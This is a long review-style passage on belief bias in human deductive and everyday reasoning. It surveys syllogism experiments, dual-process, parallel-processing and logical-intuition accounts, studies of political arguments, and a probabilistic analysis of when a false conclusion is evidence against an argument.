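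Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*, measured thinking style separately from intelligence. They used arguments of the form "A is greater than B, and B is greater than C, so A is greater than C", and a statistical model that combined people's answers with their response times. In a study of 133 people, those with a greater need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, were better at handling conflicts between logic and believability when judging validity. Intelligence mattered when people judged believability instead, with more intelligent people having more trouble with these conflicts, apparently because logic interfered with their judgments.

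These findings and the 2015 study by Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues support the prediction about thinking style. The results on working memory give weaker support to the prediction about capacity. Most of the evidence is correlational, but if people usually have enough capacity for a short syllogism, it makes sense that their willingness to reason would matter more.

### Brain imaging

If two kinds of processing produce the answers, they might involve different parts of the brain. Goel and Dolan (2003), in *Explaining modulation of reasoning by belief*, tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Fourteen people judged 120 syllogisms in the scanner. Two thirds were about familiar things such as elephants, and the rest used words that people might not know, such as "quipu". The three statements in each syllogism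 appeared one at a time, and people had about 4 to 8 seconds to answer after seeing the conclusion. Afterwards they rated each conclusion as true, false or unsure, and the researchers used these ratings to decide which problems involved a conflict for each person.

People got 83.4 per cent of no-conflict problems right and 64.5 per cent of conflict problems. Familiar material produced more activity in part of the left temporal lobe, which other studies link to retrieving meanings. Unfamiliar material produced more activity in the parietal lobes, which are involved in spatial thinking.

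On conflict problems, an area of the right prefrontal cortex was more active when people answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. Goel and Dolan took this as a sign that people who answered correctly were holding back the belief-based response. When people gave the belief-based answer instead, the ventral medial prefrontal cortex was more active. Because that area is involved in emotion, Goel and Dolan suggested that emotion might contribute to belief bias. Evans and Stanovich count these results as support for default-interventionist theories.

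The evidence is weak because the sample was tiny and the comparison between all conflict problems and all no-conflict problems found no significant difference in either direction. The suggestion about emotion is especially weak, since activity in a brain area involved in emotion doesn't show that the person felt any.

Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, made a more basic objection to how this research field measures success. Imaging studies often compare accuracy on problems with and without a conflict, and treat the difference as a measure of how well people resolve conflicts. Write H for the proportion of valid arguments that people accept and F for the proportion of invalid ones, with B for believable conclusions and U for unbelievable ones. Then:

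accuracy without conflict = ½(H<sub>B</sub> + 1 − F<sub>U</sub>)

accuracy with conflict = ½(H<sub>U</sub> + 1 − F<sub>B</sub>)

difference = ½(H<sub>B</sub> + F<sub>B</sub>) − ½(H<sub>U</sub> + F<sub>U</sub>)

The last line is the overall acceptance rate for believable conclusions minus the rate for unbelievable ones. In the second 1983 experiment, for example, people got 86.5 per cent of no-conflict problems and 48 per cent of conflict problems right. The difference of 38.5 points equals the effect of belief on acceptance, and it would be the same size whether people had struggled with the conflict or never noticed it.

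Rotello and Heit used data from abstract syllogisms to show how misleading it can be to compare accuracy on problems where belief and logic conflict with accuracy on problems where they agree. Experimenters had told one group that 85 per cent of the arguments were valid and another group that 15 per cent were, so the first group said "valid" more often. If we treat the first group's problems as "believable" and the second group's as "unbelievable", accuracy is 74 per cent without a conflict and 44 per cent with one, even though nobody has beliefs about abstract syllogisms that could conflict with logic.

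This changes the meaning of several later studies. Tsujii and Watanabe found that people with more activity in the right inferior frontal cortex did better on conflict problems relative to other problems, and concluded that this area helps people override belief. When Tsujii and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic stimulation, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of problem grew. Rotello and Heit's algebra shows that both results concern how much believability changes people's readiness to say "valid". The area may still help people hold back an answer, or it may do something else, such as track how strong an argument needs to be to count as valid.

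The algebra applies less directly to Goel and Dolan, whose main result compared right and wrong answers within the conflict problems. The right answer to a conflict problem always goes against belief, unlike the wrong one, so the extra activity could come from holding back a first response, reasoning harder about the premises, or giving an answer that feels odd. The scans are consistent with the default-interventionist model but add little support for it.

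### Belief that is neither fast nor effortless

If belief supplies the default, limiting people's time should increase its influence on other kinds of argument too. Schubert and colleagues cite 2009 work by Evans, Handley and Bacon that did not find this for conditional arguments, which start from an "if" statement. For example, if the council raises parking charges, the town centre will get busier; the council has raised parking charges; so the town centre will get busier. This argument is valid, but people who doubt the "if" statement often refuse to draw the conclusion.

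In two experiments, people drew fewer conclusions from statements they disbelieved, even when they were told to assume the statements were true. A time limit had no effect on the size of this bias. It considerably reduced the number of conclusions people drew overall, so it was clearly strict enough to affect them.

This may be evidence about conditionals more than about the model in general, because people in these experiments doubted a premise, whereas in the usual syllogism task they doubt the conclusion. But it does mean that the time-limit result from 2005 can't be generalized to belief bias as a whole.

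Schubert and colleagues also review findings that are harder to dismiss. Newman, Gibb and Thompson reported in 2017 that extra time can make people more likely to draw belief-based conclusions. Howarth, Handley and Walsh found in 2016 that a demanding second task made people worse at judging both whether conclusions were valid and whether they were believable.

Evans and Stanovich can explain an increase in belief-based answers with time, since they allow beliefs to influence Type 2 processing and don't define either type by its speed. But a theory that can accommodate either result gains less support from the one it predicted. The finding about the second task concerns working memory, which is part of their definition of the two types. If judging believability needs working memory, it isn't purely Type 1 processing. A defender could reply that following the instruction to judge believability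 takes extra work, because people have to keep the argument's validity from influencing them. This is plausible, but it assumes that people register validity without meaning to, which the original model didn't predict.

### Which answer comes first

The default-interventionist model also claims that the belief-based answer comes first and that reasoning may then replace it. None of the experiments on time limits or memory load tests this order. As Bago and De Neys (2017) explain in *Fast logic?*, people who make more errors under time pressure evidently need time to reach the correct answer, but they may spend that time reasoning from the start, without ever considering the answer that belief suggests.

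Suppose someone has ten seconds to judge the invalid cigarette argument and starts with the premises. Time runs out before they find a counterexample. They have to answer, so they say "yes" because the conclusion is obviously true. This person relied on belief only after trying to reason. Quayle and Ball's account, in which people fall back on belief when a problem overloads working memory, predicts the same increase in belief bias. So does the simplified model in the table, which specifies how often people reason correctly but not whether they consult belief before or after they try.

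Response times have the same limitation. Bago and De Neys describe an earlier study in which correct answers to conflict problems took much longer than belief-based ones, and Stupple and colleagues found that the most belief-biased people answered quickly. These results show that the logical answer usually takes longer to reach, but not that people arrive at the belief-based answer first.

There is a little direct evidence about order. Frederick, who devised the Cognitive Reflection Test, noted in 2005 that people who solved its problems had often thought of the tempting wrong answer first, judging by what they said and their scribbles in the margins. But Frederick didn't report how often this happened, and the problems are arithmetical. In the 1983 recordings of people working on syllogisms, they talked about the conclusion first in most cases but went from the premises to the conclusion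 in about a quarter, which suggests more variety. These recordings can't rule out a silent first impression, though. A proper test has to get people's answers before they can deliberate, then check whether those are the answers that belief suggests.

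## Whether people also sense logic quickly

An indirect way to test whether belief comes first is to ask people to judge only whether a conclusion is believable and see whether the argument's validity interferes with their judgments. If belief supplies a fast default and logic takes slow reasoning, people should be able to judge believability before validity can affect their answers.

Some psychologists think that people do sense validity quickly, at least in simple arguments. They call this logical intuition, a fast sensitivity to validity that needs no deliberation. Many of the experiments use conditional arguments, which come in four basic forms. Here they are for the statement "If it is a rose, then it needs water":

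| Form | Argument | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It is a rose, so it needs water. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | It doesn't need water, so it is not a rose. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | It needs water, so it is a rose. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | It is not a rose, so it doesn't need water. | No |

The last two fail because the statement leaves room for other things that need water, such as tulips.

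### When validity gets in the way of judging belief

Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011), in *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, reported five experiments in which people judged conclusions either by their validity or by their believability. The design resembles the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They have trouble naming the blue ink of the word "red" because they read the word without meaning to, whereas ink colour hardly disturbs reading. Similarly, if people respond to believability automatically, it should disturb judgments of validity more than validity disturbs judgments of believability.

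The results were the opposite. Validity affected judgments of belief more than believability affected judgments of validity, and in the later experiments people took longer to judge belief than logic. The same asymmetry appeared in the first experiment, where different people did each task, so switching between tasks can't be its only cause.

Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, suspected that the result depended on how easy the logic was. In their first experiment, 45 students judged modus ponens and modus tollens arguments. One item started with "If a child is happy, then it cries" and asked students to suppose that a child is happy. The conclusion that the child cries is valid but unbelievable. Students found out whether to judge validity or believability only when the conclusion appeared.

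The second experiment gave 84 students simple and complex syllogisms. The complex ones had the same form as the cigarette problems, but with a nonsense word for the shared category. For example, no boats are stamuses and some yachts are stamuses, so some yachts are not boats. The premises appeared three seconds before the conclusion, so that students couldn't just read the conclusion and ignore the rest. These are the percentages of correct answers in both experiments:

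| Argument | Belief, no conflict | Belief, conflict | Logic, no conflict | Logic, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 93 | 63 | 97 | 73 |
| Modus tollens | 91 | 67 | 86 | 69 |
| Simple syllogism | 87 | 73 | 90 | 72 |
| Complex syllogism | 85 | 76 | 71 | 50 |

When logic and belief conflicted, students' accuracy on modus ponens problems fell by 30 points for belief judgments and 24 points for logic judgments. On complex syllogisms, it fell by 9 points for belief and 21 for logic, and their logic judgments on the conflict problems were no better than chance.

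Trippas and colleagues describe the interference in the two middle rows as roughly equal in both directions. That description fits modus tollens less well, because the interference was 24 points in one direction and 17 in the other. This gap was as wide as the one for modus ponens, although it was not statistically significant. The shift is clearer in accuracy on the conflict problems alone. Students did 10 points better on logic than on belief with modus ponens, 2 points better with modus tollens, 1 point worse with simple syllogisms and 26 points worse with complex ones. An analysis of these problems across both experiments supported the shift (p = .009).

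The modus ponens result may exaggerate how much logic intrudes on judgments of belief. A child crying is unbelievable only if we know that the child is happy, so students had to combine the conclusion with a premise before they could judge it. The question also began "Does it follow that", even when students were supposed to judge belief. The syllogisms avoid the first problem, because "some yachts are not boats" is unbelievable on its own. Validity still interfered with judgments of belief there, by 14 points on simple syllogisms and 9 on complex ones.

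### The parallel-processing model

Handley and Trippas proposed a parallel-processing model in 2015 to explain such results. In this model, people start to process the structure of an argument and the believability of its conclusion at the same time. If both lead to the same answer, people respond quickly and accurately. If they lead to different answers, the one that needs simpler processing tends to finish first and interfere with the other. Logic often finishes first with modus ponens because the argument is so simple, but belief finishes first on the cigarette problems.

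Evans has objected that people would waste effort by starting difficult reasoning and then abandoning it whenever a fast answer arrives. Trippas and colleagues reply that simple logic may take very little effort, and that having two ways to reach an answer makes people more efficient when both give the same one.

The response times support the model less well than the accuracy does. Students judged the logic of complex syllogisms in about 12 seconds and their believability in about 8, but the default-interventionist model predicts that too. The two models' predictions differ for modus ponens, where students took between 4.2 and 4.6 seconds on both kinds of judgment, with no significant difference. Trippas and colleagues accept that their data don't definitively rule out the older model. Its defenders could say that simple arguments need only Type 1 processing and complex ones need Type 2.

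Logic may also come more easily to some people than to others. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) gave 112 students syllogisms and "either/or" arguments, and divided the students into four groups by their combined scores on tests of intelligence, numeracy and thinking style. When logic and belief conflicted, the lowest group did better at judging belief and the higher groups did better at judging logic.

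A second experiment, with 224 students, used base-rate problems, in which a stereotype conflicts with a statistic. Suppose a study includes 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a participant picked at random is described as strong. The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer more likely. High scorers again had more trouble ignoring the numbers than the stereotype, and low scorers showed the reverse. A five-second deadline didn't change this. If high scorers had needed slow reasoning to use the numbers, the deadline should have removed their advantage.

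These findings make belief bias harder to explain, because people who sense the logic early should use it when instructed to. Trippas and colleagues offer several possible reasons why they don't. Belief may be harder to suppress. People may reach a logical answer but have little confidence in it, especially when the argument is complicated. Or some people may rely on logic and others on belief, which would make the average look like a bias everyone shares.

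### The two-response method

A more direct test is the two-response method, in which people give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Thompson and others found that people hardly ever changed their first answer, which suggests that those who ended up with the right answer often had it from the start. But the study did not prevent people from reasoning before they gave their first answer.

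Bago and De Neys tried to keep people from deliberating before they answered in four experiments with syllogisms and base-rate problems. In the first, they only told people to answer as quickly as possible. They set a deadline in the second, gave people another task that occupied their working memory in the third, and did both in the fourth.

The deadline was much stricter than in earlier work, where long problems had forced researchers to allow 12 seconds. Bago and De Neys cut the text to a minimum and showed each premise for two seconds before the conclusion appeared. They then had 52 other people read the problems and click on an answer at random. For syllogisms, this took an average of 2.6 seconds after the conclusion appeared, so they gave people in the main experiment 3 seconds, about as long as it takes to read the conclusion and click.

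Bago and De Neys often found that people's first answer to a conflict problem was correct, and that they gave it quickly and with high confidence. According to the default-interventionist model, the first answer should usually be the belief-based one. The findings hardly differed between the four experiments, although only three included measures to prevent deliberation. Bago and De Neys concluded that logic and belief both produce intuitions, and that the answer depends on which intuition is stronger.

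This is good evidence that correct answers don't always start as wrong ones, but weaker evidence that people sense validity. Each person saw four conflict syllogisms, two valid and two invalid. The valid ones had the form "All dogs have four legs; puppies are dogs; therefore, puppies have four legs." The invalid ones swapped the second premise with the conclusion. Someone who immediately said "yes" to everything would get both valid ones right without sensing their validity. To rule this out, we would need evidence that people also reject invalid arguments for believable conclusions in their first answers.

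### How a conflict could trigger deliberation

The default-interventionist model has trouble explaining why people sometimes stop to think. If people have competing intuitions, the clash between them could be the reason. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) proposed a three-stage model to explain what prompts this thinking.

One valid argument is that all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, so whales can walk. In the first stage, the problem triggers one or more automatic responses. The form of the argument may suggest "yes", while knowledge of whales suggests "no". The second stage is conflict monitoring. If one response is much faster or stronger than the other, the person gives it and thinks no further. If they are closely matched, the person may notice that the two conflict.

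Noticing a conflict leads to the third stage, deliberation, but the person may still settle for the stronger response. To do better, they have to set that response aside and work out what the premises imply. In a thesis with the same title, Pennycook (2016) reported evidence that people sometimes fail to detect a conflict, and that detecting one and overriding the first response are separate steps, so bias can arise at either one.

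To measure conflict detection, researchers usually compare the conflict problems a person got wrong with the no-conflict problems the same person got right. If the person was slower or less confident on the conflict problems, researchers infer that the person sensed something was wrong. Bago and De Neys write that many studies have found these signs, along with more activity in brain regions associated with detecting conflict.

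This led De Neys and others to the fairly optimistic view that most biased people detect the conflict between logic and belief but fail to suppress the belief-based answer. On this view, a person who accepts a bad argument for a believable conclusion should feel at least a little doubt.

### Doubt in the wrong place

Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, argue that researchers have looked for doubt in response to the wrong invalid arguments. One example is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Researchers class it as a conflict problem because it is invalid but its conclusion is believable. But many people think the argument is valid and also believe its conclusion, so they have no conflict to detect. They should feel a conflict when "humans" replaces "roses", because the argument still seems valid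 to them but its conclusion is obviously false, although researchers class that version as a no-conflict problem.

In the first of two experiments, they analysed the answers of 94 students at Macquarie University, each of whom judged 64 conditional arguments and rated their confidence from 0 to 100:

| Kind of problem | Correct (per cent) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 82 | 76 |
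| Valid, unbelievable | 56 | 69 |
| Invalid, believable | 28 | 72 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 51 | 66 |

Conflict between logic and belief lowered students' confidence when the argument was valid, as the standard view predicts, but raised it when the argument was invalid. Students were right about only 28 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, yet were more confident about these than about the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

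The students also judged arguments made mostly of nonsense words, with seven seconds for each. They accepted 73 per cent of the valid ones and 66 per cent of the invalid ones, a difference that was not quite significant. With little time and no beliefs to guide them, they barely distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones. Those who accepted more invalid nonsense arguments also accepted more invalid arguments in the main task.

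Kosourikhina and Handley report that the reversed effect disappears if researchers treat the invalid arguments as ones that seem valid. This adds less than it appears to, because the new analysis compares the same two sets of answers in the opposite order, which only changes the difference from plus 9.8 points to minus 9.8.

But the whole pattern may have a simple explanation. Students were 9 or 10 points more confident when they accepted a believable conclusion than when they rejected an unbelievable one, whether or not the argument was valid. When the argument is valid, accepting the believable conclusion is correct and rejecting the unbelievable one is a mistake, so the students seem to have doubted their mistakes. When the argument is invalid, the same difference in confidence makes them seem surer of their mistakes than of their correct answers. Lower confidence in mistakes on valid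 arguments, the usual sign of conflict detection, may therefore not require any sense of logic either.

The reversal appeared again in the second experiment, which used "all" statements with 151 students, but one kind of problem in it may be misclassified. The paper lists this argument as invalid: all whales are mammals, mammals can walk, so whales can walk. If "mammals can walk" means that all mammals can, the conclusion follows. Students who hesitated over this argument may have been sensing a real conflict between valid logic and an absurd conclusion, so the first experiment is better evidence.

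### Matching words or sensing logic

If people don't sense validity, something else must explain why it interferes with their judgments of whether a conclusion is believable. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025) propose in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* that people respond to a match between the premises and the conclusion. In modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), the conclusion repeats part of the "if" statement. The invalid version in these experiments usually ends in "not Q", so the valid conclusion is usually also the one that matches.

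To separate the effects of validity and matching, Ghasemi and colleagues used pairs of arguments that are both invalid but differ in whether they match. In one matching argument, the premises are "if the tumour disappears then the cancer is cured" and "the cancer is cured", and the conclusion is "the tumour disappeared". The mismatched version starts with "if the tumour grows" and is otherwise the same. People should find the conclusion equally believable in both versions if validity interferes with judgments of belief, but more believable in the matching version if matching does.

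In the first experiment, 202 students judged arguments by logic or by belief, before and after a lesson on which forms are valid. Before the lesson, when judging by belief, they accepted the conclusions of valid arguments about 48 percentage points more often than those of invalid ones. The gap between matching and mismatched arguments was 46 points when all of them were invalid, so nearly the whole effect appeared without any difference in validity for the students to sense.

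The lesson also tested whether a sense of logic affects judgments of belief. If it does, people who learn that an argument form is invalid should be less swayed by that form when they judge belief. The students scored only 67 per cent on a short test after the first lesson, so a second experiment, with 130 students, used only modus ponens and affirming the consequent. It also made students repeat the lesson, up to three times, until they scored 90 per cent. The gap between matching and mismatched invalid arguments fell from 93 points to 21 when students judged logic, but did not reliably change when they judged belief.

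The comparison before the lesson is more convincing than the effect of the lesson, because an intuition built up over years may well survive a short lesson, whether it responds to logic or to matching words. Ghasemi and colleagues reply that the lesson was meant to activate what people already knew about "if" statements, not to build new habits. That is reasonable, but knowledge that helps people judge logic deliberately doesn't necessarily change their fast reactions.

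Matching does not explain everything, either. In the second experiment, the gap on belief judgments was 72 points when arguments differed in validity and 55 when they differed only in matching. Ghasemi and colleagues accept that logic may account for some of the remaining difference. They also found that a single underlying impression of argument strength could not explain both kinds of judgment. Deliberate reasoning about logic may have more influence on one kind, and matching may have more influence on the other.

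People may also be responding to how much the premises support the conclusion, instead of to matching words. If a tumour's disappearance means that a cancer is cured, then learning that the cancer is cured makes it more likely, though not certain, that the tumour has disappeared. The mismatched argument gives no such support. Ghasemi and colleagues leave this explanation open, and it would make the intuition much more sensible than a habit of matching words.

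### What defenders of logical intuition can say

Defenders of logical intuition can point to results outside deductive logic. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) appeared a few months before the two challenges. In the study, 45 students estimated probabilities from either stereotypes or statistics, as instructed. A score of 100 meant that an estimate fully agreed with the source the student was supposed to use. The average was 83 when stereotype and statistics agreed and 61 when they conflicted. Students also took longer when the two conflicted, about 7.6 seconds compared with 6.1. Neither effect differed reliably between the two instructions, so the statistics seem to have interfered even when students were supposed to ignore them.

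Matching words can't explain that result. But Ghasemi and colleagues point out that people could get base-rate problems right by noticing which number is larger, without knowing how to combine a statistic with a description. When Zhu and colleagues used less extreme numbers, such as 700 and 300, the averages were 67 and 57, so the effect of a conflict was about half as large. Either a weaker intuition about probability or a less striking difference between the two numbers would explain this.

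A second defence is to give up the claim that the intuitions follow logic. Before the 2025 studies, De Neys had argued in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* that there is no solid ground for treating some kinds of response as exclusively intuitive and others as exclusively deliberate. As Kosourikhina and Handley describe his more recent account, a problem can trigger any number of intuitions, none of which has to be logical, and people deliberate when the overall uncertainty is high enough. Kosourikhina and Handley's results are compatible with this account. The three-stage model can be defended in the same way, because its second stage needs only two responses that disagree.

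The defence still explains why people start to deliberate, but it makes logical intuition much less reassuring. If the competing response comes from surface features, people may feel uncertain about a good argument and comfortable with a bad one.

### Noticing a bad argument for a believable conclusion

The theories make different predictions about someone who reads that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. In the default-interventionist model, the believable conclusion inclines them to answer "yes", and they will notice the flaw only if something makes them check. In the parallel-processing model, they are more likely to notice it, provided they can process the argument's structure before they answer, which is more likely here than with the cigarette problems. In the three-stage model, they may sense a conflict if their intuition about the argument is nearly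 as strong as their belief about roses, but even then they may not act on it.

The matching account predicts worse performance in this case than the other accounts do. The argument has a familiar form and its conclusion is true, so both intuitions favor accepting it and no conflict prompts people to check it. In Kosourikhina and Handley's first experiment, students accepted most arguments of this kind and felt fairly sure about them, which fits this prediction.

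Still, the long response times of the best reasoners in Stupple and colleagues' study suggest that some people notice the flaw. They may notice it by looking for a counterexample rather than through a fast intuition. In the argument about roses, thinking of something else that needs water, such as a dog, is enough.

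## Everyday arguments, and when prior belief is good evidence

Outside the laboratory, people seldom judge syllogisms. They read a claim with a reason attached, or hear about a study on a topic they already have a view on, and nobody tells them to assume the premises are true. Belief affects how they judge these arguments too, but it is less clear that this is always a mistake, because whether a conclusion is true can help someone decide whether to be persuaded by the argument for it.

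### Claims with a reason attached

Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, tested American students on two claims: that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and that watching television violence causes people to commit real violence. Students first rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 9. The 40 students in the first experiment had strong views on both claims, for or against.

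These students read 60 one-sentence arguments, 40 of them on the two topics. They marked an argument "acceptable" if the reason supported the claim and "flawed" if it didn't. Wolfe and Kurby call the acceptable arguments "sound", meaning only that the reason is relevant. One flawed argument was that television violence causes real violence because children who watch violent programmes often comment on them. Half of the arguments supported the statement about spanking or television and half opposed it, so everyone judged some claims they believed and some they didn't.

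Students were equally good at telling acceptable arguments from flawed ones whether or not they believed the claim, but they were readier to call an argument acceptable when they believed its claim. A second experiment with 118 students and a third with 173 had the same result. The large meta-analysis of syllogism studies also found a shift in the response criterion and little or no change in discriminability (d'). Each student's d' was calculated from only ten arguments for each topic and side, so the experiments could have missed a small effect on discriminability, though three null results make a large effect unlikely.

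In the second experiment, students with no strong opinion did no better than the others, though one might have expected them to reason more clearly.

In the third experiment, students also answered questions from the American law school admission test. High scorers were better at spotting flawed arguments, but their criterion shifted with belief about as much as everyone else's. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a review by Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), similarly concludes that the tendency to favour one's own opinions when evaluating evidence has very little to do with intelligence. In some studies of syllogisms, however, belief changed the criterion less among students of higher ability.

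Skill at judging arguments may protect against belief bias more than intelligence does. Wolfe and Kurby describe a 1997 study in which Stanovich and West had people read an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal, then rate the rebuttal's quality. People whose ratings were closer to those of experts relied less on their own beliefs. Wolfe and Kurby found only a hint of this in their own data. In two of their three experiments, students with a higher d' showed less bias, but only on arguments in favour of spanking.

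Thompson and Evans (2012), in *Belief bias in informal reasoning*, asked whether belief bias in everyday arguments is the same thing as belief bias in syllogisms. Belief predicted how people rated the quality of informal arguments, as Stanovich and West had also found. But according to Wolfe and Kurby, people with a strong belief bias on formal problems did not tend to have a strong one on informal arguments. The two biases may have different causes, or noise may have hidden a real correlation, since the research on working memory suggests that individual belief bias scores are noisy. Either way, a syllogism test seems a poor way to identify people who will judge everyday arguments badly.

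### Studies of the death penalty

People's opinions also affect how they judge evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper tested this in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), using studies of the death penalty. Guess and Coppock describe this well-known experiment in detail and repeat it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020).

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Students saw the result first, then a description of the method with criticisms of it, and rated the study from −8 to 8. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the ratings.

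Guess and Coppock gave the same task to 118 people online in 2014, 50 supporters and 68 opponents. These are the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

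Both times, each side preferred the study that agreed with it by about two to three points. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same pattern.

Lord and colleagues also reported that the two sides moved further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favourable, by 1.7. The evidence for this finding is much weaker than for the first, because the researchers asked students how their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after. Every student also read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock report that no replication with before-and-after measurements has found polarisation, but Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called it real but infrequent.

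When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different combinations of studies, beliefs moved towards the evidence. Among people who started with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much. Among people with extreme views, each study that found deterrence raised belief by 0.15 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.31 points. So people can rate an unwelcome study poorly and still move their beliefs towards its finding.

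### Political syllogisms

Someone may have good reason to doubt an invented study, since one study can be wrong. This defence is weaker for a syllogism, because its form alone determines whether the conclusion follows.

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave 924 visitors to a psychology website 16 arguments with political conclusions. One was that all dangerous drugs should be illegal and marijuana is a dangerous drug, so marijuana should be illegal. Participants had strict instructions and got 73 per cent of the answers right. The more conservative they were, the more often they accepted arguments for conservative conclusions and rejected arguments for liberal ones, whether or not the arguments were valid.

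The second study, with 1,489 people, used more conversational arguments. In one, a judge holds that people may end the life of any living thing that isn't a person. The judge also thinks that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus. The argument is invalid because the first premise covers only living things that aren't persons, so it doesn't rule out ending the life of a person. Even after a short training session, people got only 53 per cent of these problems right, and their politics still influenced their answers.

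The third study used the same arguments with a nationally representative sample of 1,109 Americans, excluding moderates. Accuracy was 56 per cent. More conservative participants rated arguments for conservative conclusions as more logical, but ideology made no clear difference to ratings of arguments for liberal conclusions. Gampa and colleagues call their effects "modest in magnitude", which seems right.

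*Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick, 2020) also reports two experiments in which liberals and conservatives were each more likely to accept conclusions that fit their own politics. Some psychologists think that reflective people use their reasoning to defend their own side, which would make the bias larger among people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Calvillo and colleagues found no sign of that. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2023) describes similar results from Aspernäs and colleagues, who tested a representative Swedish sample on issues such as climate change and gender-neutral education.

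### Facts nobody has a stake in

A person can believe a conclusion without caring about it. But people usually care about the political conclusions they believe, so the experiments above can't show whether people accept bad arguments because they think the conclusion is true or because they want it to be.

The third study by Keller and colleagues helps, because the same 439 Americans judged both kinds of conclusion. Each syllogism used a nonsense word to link its two categories, so people had no beliefs about the premises. Some conclusions were plain facts or falsehoods, such as that all steel hammers are hard, or soft. Others expressed liberal or conservative views on subjects such as gun control and immigration. Converted from accuracy into acceptance rates, the percentages are:

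| Conclusions | Valid, believed | Valid, disbelieved | Invalid, believed | Invalid, disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts and falsehoods, everyone | 92 | 74 | 60 | 33 |
| Political, very liberal people | 87 | 74 | 60 | 48 |
| Political, very conservative people | 91 | 74 | 60 | 41 |

In the political rows, "believed" means that the conclusion matched the person's political side. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, people accepted true conclusions about 22 percentage points more often than false ones. Very liberal people favoured their own side's conclusions by about 12 points and very conservative people by 18. The political effect was mostly even smaller among people with milder views.

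So people don't need a stake in a conclusion to show belief bias, and having one doesn't obviously make it worse. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the political effect, because nobody doubts that steel hammers are hard, while a committed conservative may well doubt that *all* expansions of health care are bankrupting the country. There were also only 43 very liberal and 39 very conservative people. A better test would use political and nonpolitical conclusions that people believe equally firmly.

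The top row is also consistent with the signal detection work. Its d' is 1.15 for true conclusions and 1.08 for false ones, although these figures pool everyone's answers. People seem to have told valid arguments from invalid ones about equally well in both cases, but to have been more willing to call an argument valid when they knew its conclusion was true.

### What a false conclusion reveals

What people know about a conclusion can help them judge the premises. Gampa and colleagues give an example from earlier research: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. The argument is valid, so anyone who knows that cigarettes are unhealthy can tell that a premise is false, even before noticing that the first one is absurd.

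A false conclusion therefore proves that an argument is unsound, while a true one is weaker evidence in the other direction. Suppose that 60 out of every 100 arguments a person meets are sound, and that unsound arguments reach a true conclusion half the time. All 60 sound arguments have true conclusions, as do 20 of the 40 unsound ones. If the person learns only that the conclusion is true, the probability that the argument is sound is

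P(sound | true conclusion) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.75

If the person learns that the conclusion is false, the probability that the argument is sound falls by 60 points to zero, because none of the 20 arguments with false conclusions is sound. Learning that the conclusion is true raises the probability by 15 points. Someone who judged arguments this way would be affected much more by disbelief than by belief, as Quayle and Ball's students were. However, the students had been asked to judge validity rather than soundness.

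A false conclusion can be evidence that an argument is invalid, but it isn't proof, since the fault may be in a premise. Suppose that 20 of the 40 unsound arguments are invalid and 20 are valid but have a false premise, and that half of each group reach a false conclusion. Before learning whether the conclusion is true, the person should think an argument has an 80 per cent chance of being valid. If the conclusion is false, that drops to 50 per cent, because 10 of the 20 arguments with false conclusions are valid. A person who meets arguments like these therefore has good reason to check the logic more carefully when the conclusion is false.

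Believability is no clue to validity in the usual belief-bias experiment, because the researchers make half of the believable conclusions and half of the unbelievable ones valid. Participants don't know this, but they are told to assume the premises are true. That instruction should also make their beliefs irrelevant, because what they know about real cigarettes, for example, is not evidence about an imagined world in which the premises are true.

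If the premises are true, however, knowing that the conclusion is false shows that the argument is invalid. Humans need water but are not flowers, which shows that the argument about roses and flowers has an invalid form. People who spot the flaw this way are using a belief about the conclusion, and they are reasoning correctly.

### Degrees of belief

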